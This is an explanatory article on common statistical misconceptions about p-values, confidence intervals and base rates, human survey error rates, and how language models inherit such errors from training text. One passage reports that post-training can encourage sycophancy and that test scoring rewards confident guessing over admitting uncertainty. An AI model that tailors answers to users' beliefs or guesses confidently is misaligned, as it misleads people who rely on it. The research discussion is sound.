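# Statistical misconceptions in language models: how models pick them up from web text, repeat them and respond to users who hold them

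## What are the common statistical misconceptions?

A statistical misconception is a persistent wrong idea about a statistical concept. A well-known example is "p = 0.03, so there is a 97% chance that the drug works." This is false because, if the drug was unlikely to work to begin with, the chance that it works can still be well below one half after such a result. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2017) describes this belief as "firmly lodged in the minds of many experimenters". Papers, lecture notes and web pages contain this and other errors alongside correct statements. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, learn from that text. People now ask them questions they once took to a textbook or a colleague, so it matters how often the models repeat the errors and whether they correct users who already hold them.

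### The basic terms

Suppose researchers give a drug to a randomly chosen half of their patients and a placebo to the other half, then compare the average recovery in the two groups. Some difference will appear even if the drug does nothing, because no two groups of patients are alike. A significance test compares the observed difference with the differences that this variation alone would produce. The table gives the vocabulary for such a trial.

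| Term | Correct reading | Usual wrong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The hypothesis under test, here that drug and placebo work equally well | A non-significant result shows that it is true |
| p-value, say 0.03 | If the null hypothesis and all other assumptions of the statistical model hold, 3% of such trials would show a difference at least as large as this one | The null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true |
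| Significance level, say 0.05 | A cut-off that the researchers fix in advance; if the null hypothesis and the other assumptions hold, 5% of trials give a p-value at or below it | Only 5% of significant findings are false |
| Power, say 80% | If the drug has an effect of a stated size, 80% of such trials give a significant result | After a non-significant result, there is a 20% chance that the drug works after all |
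| 95% confidence interval | A range from a procedure that covers the true effect in 95% of repeated trials, if the assumptions hold | This particular range has a 95% chance of containing the true effect |

All five wrong readings have close counterparts among the 25 that Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) corrected in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The paper stresses a phrase that most textbook definitions of the p-value omit, "all other assumptions". In the drug trial, these include random allocation and that nobody ran several analyses and reported only the one with the smallest p-value. A small p-value means the data would be unusual if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions were true. It does not show which of them failed, and the fault may lie in the null hypothesis or in the conduct of the study. *The P-Value Chronicles*, by Chamberlain,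 Ross and colleagues, demonstrates this with simulations that compute p-values as if the data followed the bell-shaped normal distribution when they actually follow a very lopsided one, and the results can mislead badly.

People easily confuse the significance level with the p-value, since both are small numbers and some authors call the p-value the "observed significance level". Researchers choose the significance level when they design the study, before they see any data, and later calculate the p-value from the data.

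Power depends on the size of the study and the size of the effect. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) reports simulations in which a test with 16 people in each group had 78% power to detect a difference of one standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). With four people in each group, the power fell to 22%. Like the significance level, power describes how a procedure performs over many uses. If a drug works and researchers conclude from one trial that it does not, they are wrong, whatever the power was.

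Confidence intervals also come from hypothesis tests. Researchers can test any effect size, not only zero. For example, they can test whether the data fit a true difference of 5 or 12 points. The effect sizes with a p-value above 0.05 typically form a range, which is the 95% confidence interval.

### The inverse-probability fallacy

The sentence about the 97% chance is an example of the inverse-probability fallacy, which is mistaking the probability of the data given a hypothesis for the probability of the hypothesis given the data. The two can differ greatly. For example, nearly all professional basketball players are tall, but very few tall people are professional basketball players. Researchers calculate a p-value by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so the p-value cannot also be the probability that the hypothesis is true. Greenland and colleagues point out that the popular variant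 "the p-value is the probability that chance alone produced the result" is the same mistake, because "chance alone" means that the null hypothesis and the rest of the model are correct.

Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities. For a hypothesis H and data D, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior probability, which is how probable the hypothesis was before the data came in. The rule is easier to use with odds:

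odds of a real effect after the data = likelihood ratio × odds before the data

A p-value alone can't tell you the probability that a drug works. Calculating that requires the prior odds and the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if the drug works divided by their probability if it doesn't. A p-value provides neither the prior odds nor the probability of the data if the drug works.

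Colquhoun gives an example in which researchers test 1,000 candidate drugs, 100 of which work. The tests have a power of 0.80, so 80 of the 100 drugs that work give a significant result. The significance threshold is 0.05, so 5% of the 900 drugs that don't work, or 45, also give a significant result by chance. So 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36%, are false positives.

The odds form gives the same answer. The prior odds that a drug works are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. A significant result has a probability of 0.80 if the drug works and 0.05 if it does not, so the likelihood ratio is 16. The odds afterwards are 16 to 9, a 64% probability that the drug works. The 5% is the share of the 900 useless drugs that produce false alarms, which is 45 drugs. The mistake is to read it as the share of the 125 discoveries that are false. Lower power raises that share, because the number of true discoveries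 falls while the false alarms stay at 45. At a power of 0.20, there are 20 true discoveries, and about 70% of the significant results are false.

The 36% is the rate for all results with p-values at or below 0.05, not for a result at exactly 0.05. Results at 0.05 are the weakest in that group, which also includes results with p = 0.0001, where the evidence against the null hypothesis is much stronger. Greenland and colleagues compare the difference to that between a height of 2 metres and a height of at most 2 metres, which includes small children. To find the rate for results just below 0.05, Colquhoun simulated 100,000 tests of a real effect and 100,000 tests of no effect, and kept only those with a p-value between 0.045 and 0.05. This left 1,424 tests of a real effect and 511 tests of no effect. So if real and absent effects are equally common, 26% of these barely significant results are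 false positives. If only one tested hypothesis in ten is true, as in the example of the 1,000 drugs, the figure is 76%.

The 97% in the opening sentence is much too high. In his later paper, Colquhoun calculates the chance that a finding with a given p-value is false in a trial with good power. If the drug was as likely as not to work before the trial, that chance is 14% at p = 0.025 and 27% at p = 0.05. If the drug had one chance in ten of working, the figures are 60% and 76%. At p = 0.03, which lies between those two p-values, the chance that the drug works is therefore between 73% and 86% in the first case and between 24% and 40% in the second.

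Statisticians disagree about these numbers, mostly because of the prior, the assumed share of tested effects that are real. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, call the assumption that one tested effect in ten is real "wholly unrealistic" as a basis for choosing a p-value threshold, though they admit that they know the true share no better than Colquhoun does. If half of the 1,000 hypotheses are true, the tests yield 400 true and 25 false significant results, so only 6% of the discoveries are false. Colquhoun (2019), in *A response to critiques of 'The reproducibility of research'*, concedes that there are endless ways to calculate the risk and that his choice among them was arbitrary. Chamberlain and colleagues argue more broadly that well-known criticisms of p-values rest on doubtful priors. The 36% is therefore best read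 as an illustration, not an estimate of how much published research is wrong. Treating the p-value alone as the rate of false findings is still a fallacy, because the same p-value can go with a rate of 6% or 36%, depending on what the researchers chose to test.

### The other families

Many readers take a non-significant result to mean "no effect". A small study can easily miss a large effect, and several inconclusive studies can be conclusive when combined. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five non-significant studies, each with p = 0.10, that together yield p = 0.01. Many readers also dichotomize results, treating those on either side of the significance threshold as different in kind. Two trials can observe the same benefit but report p = 0.13 and p = 0.003 only because the second measured it twice as precisely. A reader who looks only at the threshold will conclude that the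 trials conflict.

Others take significance for importance. With enough patients, a difference too small for any patient to notice will produce a tiny p-value.

People often misread a 95% confidence interval as having a 95% chance of containing the true value, which is a version of the inverse-probability fallacy. A reported interval, such as 0.72 to 2.88, either contains the true value or does not. The 95% is the share of intervals that would contain it if the procedure were repeated many times. A Bayesian 95% credible interval does have a 95% probability of containing the true value, but calculating it requires a prior for the effect size. It is also wrong to read a 95% confidence interval as having a 95% chance of containing the next study's estimate. Greenland and colleagues put that chance at 83% for two studies of equal precision.

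Base-rate neglect is judging how likely something is from new evidence while ignoring how common it was to begin with. Colquhoun gives a simplified court case in which the evidence is 250 times as probable if the suspect is guilty as if the suspect is innocent. The prior odds of guilt are 1 to 1,000, so even after the evidence, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of innocence. People make the same error with positive tests for rare diseases.

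The last family of misconceptions, mistaking association for cause, has less to do with probability than with how the data arose. If coffee drinkers live longer than other people, a small p-value makes chance a poor explanation, but the two groups may also differ in age, income or smoking, which could account for the gap. The drug trial supports a causal conclusion because random allocation tends to even out such differences.

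### The 2016 statement on p-values

In 2016 the American Statistical Association (ASA), which had not previously taken positions on specific matters of statistical practice, issued a statement against the commonest of these errors. Wasserstein and Lazar, in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, trace it to a question that the statistician George Cobb put to an ASA forum in 2014. Why do colleges teach p = 0.05? Because scientists and journal editors use it. And why do they use it? Because they learned it in college. More than two dozen experts of different schools worked on the text, and they found points of intense disagreement as easily as points of agreement. Six principles survived:

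1. A p-value can indicate how badly the data fit a specified statistical model.
2. It does not measure the probability that the hypothesis is true, or the probability that random chance alone produced the data.
3. Nobody should base a scientific conclusion or a policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.
4. Proper inference requires full reporting, including how many analyses the researchers ran and how they chose the ones to publish.
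5. Neither a p-value nor statistical significance measures how large or how important an effect is.
6. By itself, a p-value is not a good measure of the evidence for or against a hypothesis.

Wasserstein and Lazar stress that none of this was new to statisticians, but agreement ended soon after. In 2019 an editorial in the ASA's own journal called for an end to the phrase "statistically significant". The association's president then convened a task force, which replied in *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* (Amstat News, 2021) that p-values and significance tests, properly applied and interpreted, are important tools that researchers should not abandon. Matthews (2026), who has reported on the controversy for 30 years, finds gradual change but no revolution a decade after Wasserstein and Lazar's statement. He also recalls that the US National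 Academies urged researchers to use statistical inference properly in a 2019 report on replication, then had to correct the report's garbled definition of the p-value.

Writing about p-values includes errors, warnings against those errors, and real disputes among experts. Experts disagree, for example, about whether science should give up the word "significant", so a language model's answer is not a mistake if it favors either side. It is settled, however, that a p-value is not the probability of the null hypothesis, and an answer that defines it that way repeats a misconception.

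### Misconceptions, slips and language models

A wrong answer can come from a misconception or from a simple slip. Someone who divides 45 by 125 and writes 26% has miscalculated and will probably correct it on a second look. But if they answer 5% because "that is what the significance level means", they will give the same answer whatever the numbers are. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), who studied how people misread a formal logic used to specify software, note that people may also answer wrongly because they misunderstood the question, were tired or ticked the wrong box. To tell these cases apart from wrong ideas, they asked participants to explain their reasoning aloud. In *Students' misconceptions of statistical inference*, Castro Sotos, Vanhoof and colleagues (2007) count a misunderstanding as a misconception if it results in a documented, systematic pattern of error. This criterion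 does not require access to anyone's thoughts, so it suits language models well. Researchers can establish such a pattern by asking a model many versions of a question, without first settling whether it has ideas at all.

A language model is a mathematical function, with billions of adjustable numbers, that predicts text. Developers train it in two stages. In pre-training, they run it over a huge collection of web pages, books, papers and computer code, and adjust the numbers so that the model gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. They filter the collection for quality, but the model still learns to predict the likely continuation, whether or not it is true. People often complete "a p-value of 0.03 means that" with a mistake, so the likely continuation can be wrong. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by showing it examples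 of good answers, adjusting it towards answers that human or AI raters prefer, and rewarding it for solving problems whose solutions a program can check.

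## How are the misconceptions measured, and how common are they among people?

Statistics educators measure misconceptions with concept inventories, which are multiple-choice tests whose wrong options each match a known misconception. They use these tests because an ordinary exam question, such as one that asks for the p-value of a data set, shows whether a student can calculate but gives little idea of what the student thinks the number means. Researchers now give some inventory questions to language models and use the human results for comparison.

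### How one item works

In a 1995 study in Israel, Falk and Greenbaum told 53 psychology students that a test had given a significant result at a level chosen in advance. They then asked what this meant. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies of this kind, reprint the five options:

1. *We proved that the null hypothesis is not true.* This is the fallacy of proof, which takes a significant result for certainty.
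2. *We proved that the alternative hypothesis is true.* This is also the fallacy of proof, now about the hypothesis that there is a difference.
3. *We showed that the null hypothesis is improbable.* This is the inverse-probability fallacy.
4. *We showed that the alternative hypothesis is probable.* This is the inverse-probability fallacy again, about the hypothesis that researchers usually hope to support.
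5. *None of these.* This is the correct answer.

Option 3 is a mistake, even though a significant result usually counts against the null hypothesis. If a real effect was unlikely to begin with, the null hypothesis can still be probable after a significant result, as in Colquhoun's simulation.

Only 13.2% of the students chose the correct answer. *The Null Ritual* (Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch, 2004) adds that the students had first read a classic article warning against such conclusions.

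### Six false statements about a t-test

Many later surveys reuse a list of six true-or-false statements that Michael Oakes published in 1986. The statements are about a researcher who compares an experimental group with a control group, 20 people in each, using a t-test (a significance test for the difference between two averages), and gets p = 0.01. All six are false. Oakes gave the list to 70 British academic psychologists, and Haller and Krauss (2002) repeated the exercise at German universities in *Misinterpretations of Significance*. The table shows the percentage of each group of respondents that marked each statement as true, as Gigerenzer and colleagues report it.

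| Statement (shortened) | 44 German psychology students | 39 German academics not teaching statistics | 30 German statistics teachers | 70 British psychologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The null hypothesis is absolutely disproved | 34 | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| 2. You have found the probability that the null hypothesis is true | 32 | 26 | 17 | 36 |
| 3. The experimental hypothesis is absolutely proved | 20 | 13 | 10 | 6 |
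| 4. You can deduce the probability that the experimental hypothesis is true | 59 | 33 | 33 | 66 |
| 5. If you reject the null hypothesis, you know the probability that you are wrong | 68 | 67 | 73 | 86 |
| 6. If you repeated the experiment many times, 99% of the results would be significant | 41 | 49 | 37 | 60 |

Statement 5 is the hardest to recognize as false. Rejecting the null hypothesis is a mistake only if the hypothesis is true, so the probability of a mistake is the probability that the hypothesis is true. A p-value does not provide that probability.

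Statement 6 is the replication fallacy, the belief that 1 − p is the chance that a repeat of the study will also be significant. That chance is actually the power of the repeat, which depends on the true size of the effect. If the true effect were the same size as the observed effect, about three quarters of repeats would be significant at the 0.05 level.

None of the 44 students rejected all six statements, although all had passed a course that covered significance tests. Six of the 30 academics who taught statistics rejected all six, as did 4 of the 39 who did not. The students accepted an average of 2.5 statements and both groups of academics accepted about two, so the statistics teachers did hardly better on average than their colleagues.

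The wording of a survey statement can greatly change how many people accept it. Only 17% of the statistics teachers accepted that the test gives the probability of the null hypothesis, but 73% accepted that it gives the probability of being wrong if you reject that hypothesis, which amounts to the same claim. Some of them may have been thinking of the significance level, which is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis *if* it is true. A survey with only one of these statements could have made the fallacy look either uncommon or widespread, depending on which it used.

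Gigerenzer and colleagues trace the errors to the first textbooks that taught psychologists to use significance tests. The most popular one in the 1940s was probably J. P. Guilford's, published in 1942. Guilford wrote that a test result could show that a hypothesis "is probably correct" or "probably wrong", and he alternated between correct and incorrect explanations of the significance level.

In *P-Value, Confidence Intervals, and Statistical Inference*, Lyu, Peng and Hu (2018) gave a Chinese translation of the list to 362 students and researchers in psychology and related fields, and 99% accepted at least one statement. They also corrected the test's degrees of freedom, a number that depends on the sample size, from 18 to 38 because the question describes two groups of 20 people. The error in earlier versions does not change the answers.

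### Six false statements about a confidence interval

Critics of p-values often recommend confidence intervals as a clearer alternative. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, tested whether people understand them any better. In their scenario, a Professor Bumbledorf reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean. Respondents again judge six statements, all of which the researchers count as false. The table gives the percentage of respondents who accepted each statement.

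| Statement (shortened) | 442 first-year students | 34 master's students | 118 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The true mean has at least a 95% chance of being above 0 | 51 | 32 | 38 |
| 2. The true mean has less than a 5% chance of being 0 | 55 | 44 | 47 |
| 3. The null hypothesis that the true mean is 0 is likely to be incorrect | 73 | 68 | 86 |
| 4. The true mean has a 95% chance of lying between 0.1 and 0.4 | 58 | 50 | 59 |
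| 5. We can be 95% confident that the range from 0.1 to 0.4 contains the true mean | 49 | 50 | 55 |
| 6. In 95% of repeated experiments, the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 | 66 | 79 | 58 |

Statement 6 is wrong because the true mean is fixed, and only the interval would change if the professor repeated the experiment. The correct reading, that 95% of the intervals from repeated experiments would contain the true mean, was not on the list.

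The researchers accepted 3.45 of the six statements on average, and the first-year students accepted 3.51, although these students had not yet taken a class on statistical inference. Only 8 first-year students and 3 researchers rejected all six, and no master's students did. Researchers who rated their own statistical experience highly did no better than the rest.

These totals are weaker evidence of misconceptions than they look, because respondents had to choose "true" or "false" and could not answer "I don't know". Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would accept three of the six on average, and would reject all six only once in 64 attempts. The first-year students' scores are close to that, so they may reflect guesses by people who had never studied the subject rather than misconceptions. The Chinese figure of 99% has the same weakness, because 98% of coin-tossers would also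 accept at least one statement.

Rates for single statements are better evidence. The German statistics teachers were not guessing, since 10% accepted that the null hypothesis was absolutely disproved and 73% accepted that they knew their chance of being wrong. The errors also persisted when the list included a true statement. Hoekstra and colleagues report that when Oakes added the correct interpretation to his list, respondents still accepted about two false statements on average, and only about 11% accepted the correct one.

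Researchers also dispute whether all the statements on intervals are false. Miller and Ulrich suggested that respondents may have understood some of them in an unusual but correct way. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) set out to answer this objection in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*. Statement 3 is vague because "likely" has no fixed meaning. Hoekstra and colleagues mark Statement 5 as false because the 95% describes the procedure and not the range from 0.1 to 0.4, but the statement is a common textbook phrase, and a researcher who accepts it may only be repeating what a teacher said.

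A Spanish team repeated the survey with two extra statements that it considered correct. One was that anyone who places the true mean between 0.1 and 0.4 has a 0.95 probability of being right. Lytsy and colleagues reject this because it assigns a probability to a fixed value after the data have been collected. Hoekstra and colleagues acknowledge that a confidence interval can have the same endpoints as a Bayesian credible interval, for which statement 4 would be true, but they consider it a mistake to treat the two as interchangeable. Accepting statement 4 or 5 is therefore weaker evidence of confusion than accepting that a t-test has absolutely proved something.

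### Tests that cover more ground

Greenland and colleagues list and correct 25 misinterpretations of p-values, confidence intervals and power, with explanations. The list has no data on how many people hold each one, but anyone can turn its entries into true-or-false questions.

The Comprehensive Assessment of Outcomes in Statistics (CAOS) covers a whole introductory course, from reading graphs to interpreting p-values, in 40 multiple-choice items. delMas, Garfield and colleagues developed it over three years and describe it in *Assessing Students’ Conceptual Understanding After a First Course in Statistics* (2007). All 18 experts who reviewed the final version agreed that it measures basic outcomes suited to a first course. Among 763 students at 20 American colleges and universities, the average score rose from 44.9% before such a course to 54.0% after it. Amick (2013), in *Students’ Misconceptions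 About Introductory Statistics Topics*, reports a similar average of 53% for 17,655 American students who took the test after a course between 2005 and 2012.

One of the hardest items was about the purpose of randomization in an experiment, which is to produce groups with similar characteristics. Only 12% answered correctly after the course. About 30% thought it makes the results more accurate, and another 30% thought it reduces sampling error. This suggests they confused random assignment to groups with random sampling from a population.

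Some misconceptions became more common during the course. The share of students who inferred causation from a correlation rose from 27% to 36%. The share who thought rejecting the null hypothesis means it is definitely false went from 27% to 32%, though this rise was not statistically significant.

Asking people only for the right definition of a p-value can miss their misconceptions. After the course, 387 students accepted a correct interpretation of a p-value, but only 5% of them also rejected two wrong ones: that it is the probability that the treatment works, and that it is the probability that the treatment does not work. Another 56% accepted one of these, and 39% accepted both, although the two contradict each other for nearly any p-value. Many students had evidently learned to recognize the correct interpretation without seeing that it rules out the others.

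CAOS also measures individuals better than the six-statement lists do. Students who do well on some of its items tend to do well on the rest, which suggests that the total measures something stable. Lyu and colleagues found low reliability for their two short lists, as one might expect when each of the six questions addresses a different error. Such lists can show how common an error is in a group, but one person's total out of six is not very informative.

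### Error rates among professionals

Lytsy and colleagues' review, published in November 2026, brings together studies from 1963 to 2024 with more than 15,000 participants. They include students, researchers, doctors and statisticians but not the general public. The questions and groups differed so much that the reviewers did not calculate an overall error rate. They did find misunderstandings in every kind of group:

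- Of 397 doctors, dentists and medical students in Britain, 19% correctly interpreted a significant result.
- Of 247 Australian general practitioners, 29% correctly interpreted p = 0.05.
- In a Swedish study, 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered two questions on whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability.
- About a third of 707 American pharmacists and pharmacy students believed that statistical significance guarantees clinical significance.
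- In several American surveys of medical residents and nursing teachers, between 12% and 46% gave correct answers on confidence intervals.

Confidence intervals seem to prevent some errors, even if people misread them. When Australian students saw non-significant results presented as significance tests, 39% concluded that there was no effect, compared with 13% when they saw confidence intervals.

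Some surveys had mistakes in their answer keys. One asked 440 researchers and doctors in Saudi Arabia what a p-value is and offered three definitions, all wrong. It marked "the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true" as correct, but that describes the significance level. In a Greek survey of medical residents, the best answer was supposed to be that the true value had a "95% likelihood" of lying inside a particular confidence interval, so residents who held that misconception scored a point.

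*Not a panacea* (Eisenhut, Wiemann and colleagues, 2026) used questions closer to what doctors read. In the study, 121 German-speaking medical students each read three invented abstracts of medical studies and judged six false statements after each one. On average, they accepted between 1.76 and 2.85 of the six, depending on the abstract and how much statistical detail it gave. Students in later semesters did no better than those in earlier ones. In a separate question, 22% agreed that a p-value of 0.72 must be a calculation error because p-values are not supposed to be that large.

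Most of the students mistook statistical significance for clinical relevance. One abstract described a cholesterol drug tested on 15,000 patients, with p < 0.001 but an effect of only about an eighth of a standard deviation. 88% agreed that the result showed a clinically relevant difference when the abstract gave only the sample size and p-value, and 61% agreed when it also gave the averages and the effect size. This drop is harder to interpret because the researchers had swapped the two averages in the more detailed versions, so the drug appeared to raise cholesterol slightly while the text described a reduction. No student commented on the discrepancy.

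Most of these surveys show people a statement and ask them to judge it. The statement can alert them to an error they would otherwise make, or suggest an idea they would not have had. Evidence from people's own words is scarcer, but it also suggests that the misconceptions are common. When the Australian general practitioners explained their answers, they most often described the p-value as the probability of a hypothesis or as a simple threshold for declaring one drug better. Hoekstra and colleagues also cite an analysis of published articles from 2006. More than half of the articles presented a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect, and about a fifth presented a significant result as absolute proof of an effect.

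## How does an error in web text become an error in a model?

Language models learn from what people write, which can be less accurate than their answers to surveys. A researcher who would reject "a non-significant result proves there is no effect" in a survey may still report a non-significant result in a paper as "the drug had no effect". A model inherits such an error only if people publish it often, pre-training makes it a likely continuation, and post-training fails to remove it.

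### Errors in textbooks, papers and web pages

Cassidy, Dimova and colleagues (2019), in *Failing Grade*, examined 30 introductory psychology textbooks, including the best sellers in the United States and Canada. Of the 28 that define or explain statistical significance, 25 (89%) get it wrong. 24 of the 28 describe a significant result as having less than a 5% probability of being due to chance, and only two give the null hypothesis a probability below 5%. Greenland and colleagues treat these as the same mistake, but the difference matters here because a model learns wordings. The explanations are so similar that Cassidy and colleagues suspect the textbook writers drew on similar sources. But Haller and Krauss found eight different interpretations of a significant result within three pages of another popular textbook, according to *Hypothesis testing and confidence interval misinterpretations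 in textbooks*, a draft review.

Journal articles seldom define a p-value, but they routinely describe results in words. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles that discussed their own non-significant results, drawn from ten psychology journals. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treat the result as showing no effect, while only 4% to 8% raise the possibility that the effect exists and the study missed it. They found no significant change between 2009 and 2021.

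Those figures may be somewhat high. When an article contained several relevant statements, the researchers chose the one that best revealed its authors' understanding, which was very often an incorrect one. They also counted softer phrases, such as "the groups were similar". Three earlier counts gave 38%, 63% and 72%, though Murphy and colleagues think the first and last are probably too low because of the methods used.

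The problem extends beyond psychology. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, in *Beyond “non-significant” results*, call it one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. Times Higher Education's *‘Flawed’ use of non-significant data ‘killing further research’* (2026) reports their figure that it occurs in about half of research papers and conference presentations. According to Tomek, authors write that they "did not detect a significant difference", and later papers that cite them shorten this to "there was no difference". One reader objected that trained scientists interpret the results correctly whatever the wording. Perhaps they do, but a language model learns from the shortened wording without a scientist's background for interpreting it.

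Causal claims have spread too. The University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License* analyzes 194,631 cross-sectional articles in the social sciences. Such studies observe people at one point in time and generally can't show what causes what. Yet 46% of the articles used causal language in their titles or abstracts, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026). The yearly share rose from 20% in 2000 to 60%. The researchers classified the articles with language models, so these figures depend on the models' accuracy.

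Counts of statistical errors in ordinary web pages, or in the collections that developers train on, are harder to find. *A bad definition of statistical significance from the U.S. Department of Health* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, described two unsourced paragraphs about significance on an official American health website as "so full of errors". But the web also contains many corrections. Wikipedia's article *p-value*, for example, gives a correct definition and quotes the American Statistical Association's statement to rebut the usual wrong one.

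Corrections would make statistical errors in web text difficult to count, because they repeat the errors they correct. The American Statistical Association states that p-values "do not measure the probability that the studied hypothesis is true", and a program that searched for the wrong definition would count this statement as an example of it. It would be best to count errors in the training data itself, since developers filter web text and may change the balance between errors and corrections.

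### What prediction training rewards

In pre-training, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. The penalty is small if the model gave that text a high probability and large if it gave it a low one, whether or not the text is true. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

A toy example with invented numbers shows the consequence. Suppose that 60% of the general web pages that define a p-value give one wrong definition and 40% give the right one. If the model gives the wrong definition a probability of q, the average penalty is:

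−0.6 × ln(q) − 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

The average penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when the model gives the wrong definition a probability of q = 0.6. A model that gave the right definition a probability of 90% would have an average penalty of 1.42, and further training would push it back towards the error.

The answer a user sees also depends on how the program picks it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples drawn from it. The program can sample, drawing answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, or it can always take the likeliest. A setting called temperature allows choices in between. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them to total 100%, which favours the likelier answer. The table adds a second invented context, statistics journals, in which only 20%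 of the definitions are wrong.

| The text so far resembles | Wrong definitions in the training text | Wrong answers when sampling | Wrong answers at temperature 0.5 | Wrong answers when always taking the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general web page | 60% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| A statistics journal | 20% | 20% | 6% | 0% |

The same model can give the wrong definition every time in one context and never in another, which is one reason error rates depend on the prompt. A model could also define the p-value correctly, as Wikipedia does, and still write "there was no effect" when it drafts the discussion section of a psychology paper.

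In real text, people phrase the same idea in many ways. Suppose the 60% of pages that are wrong are split evenly among three different definitions, while the 40% that are right all use the same words. The most likely single answer is then the right one, even though most pages are wrong. A model is therefore more likely to pick up a stable error from textbooks that all repeat the same wrong phrase than from textbooks that each make a different mistake.

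A model is calibrated when its probabilities match the actual frequencies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the standard training penalty naturally leads to a form of calibration. Its main results concern errors that arise even if every training document is true. A model learns to produce sentences that look like statements of birthdays, but a birthday that appears only once in the training text gives it no pattern for working out other people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a newly pre-trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

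That mechanism can't explain statistical misconceptions. An earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), finds no statistical reason why pre-training should produce false statements about facts that recur in the training text, and the meaning of a p-value recurs constantly. Kalai and colleagues treat the repetition of common errors separately, as "garbage in, garbage out". They don't analyze it formally because they consider the principle self-evident.

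### Imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that is likely given the model's training text. The paper contrasts these falsehoods with errors that come from incomplete learning. For example, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answered "14812" when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. A model that learned its training text better should make fewer errors of this second kind but produce more imitative falsehoods.

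To test whether models repeat popular misconceptions, researchers wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of one. The best model they tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 gave a true but useless answer, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

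The low scores might have had another cause. The researchers had dropped many draft questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so those that remained might simply have had phrasing that confused it. They made three checks:

- They tested GPT-Neo/J, a family of models that had played no part in choosing the questions. Its larger models also did worse.
- They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models then did better.
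- They paraphrased the questions. The scores hardly changed.

These checks make odd phrasing an unlikely explanation, though Lin and colleagues say they could not rule out weaknesses related to the meaning of the questions. The evidence is also indirect, since none of the checks involved examining the training text.

Later models did not follow this pattern. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published in January 2025, reported that the most capable models often had the highest scores. The best model in that comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. Even models without post-training seemed to improve with size. These results contradict the simple prediction that models repeat popular errors more often as they learn web text better. One possible reason is that larger models are better at telling contexts apart, so they answer a carefully worded question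 the way a careful source would. Better filtering of the training text could also raise scores.

TruthfulQA scores call for some caution. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that simple rules could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without using the questions. The TruthfulQA team replaced it with a version that offers one true and one false answer. *Judging by the cover* reports that six surface features, such as the number of words and negations, still help distinguish the true answers from the false ones. A high score on general knowledge is also weak evidence of accuracy in a specialized subject like statistics, as Lin and colleagues warned.

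### What post-training changes

Post-training removes some inherited errors. Kalai and colleagues say it reduces errors such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The TruthfulQA team likewise found that models without post-training score well below chat models of similar general ability. Post-training changes the same numbers in which the model stores what it learned before, so it is not a detachable filter, as Lin stresses in *Six misconceptions*. It can also worsen calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts from OpenAI in which GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers match its accuracy well before reinforcement learning (training by rewards) and less well afterwards. The 60% in the toy example therefore applies to a model before post-training, and an assistant built from it could do better or worse.

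Post-training may leave statistical errors in place or even strengthen them. It relies on raters, and if most of the German statistics teachers missed a false statement about the probability of being wrong, raters with ordinary training are unlikely to mark a model down for it. Raters may also prefer a familiar definition to a correct one that sounds awkward. They may prefer answers that agree with them, which encourages sycophancy (fitting the answer to what the user believes, even when that makes it less accurate). If developers reward answers that match an answer key, the key may be wrong, as it was in the Saudi survey.

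The way tests are scored could add to the problem. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nearly all give no credit for "I don't know", which rewards confident guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a user asks "p = 0.03, so how likely is it that the drug works?", the correct reply is that nobody can calculate this from the p-value alone. A model that has learned to always give an answer may reply "97%". Experiments are needed to measure how strongly any of these pressures affects statistical answers.

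### Explanations other than inheritance

A model can also reason badly about a subject that its training text covers correctly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems step by step, spelled out the word and reliably found one. If the two models learned from similar text, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the text did not cause the error. Some statistical errors could arise in the same way. A model might describe Bayes' rule correctly and still leave out the base rate when applying it to a patient.

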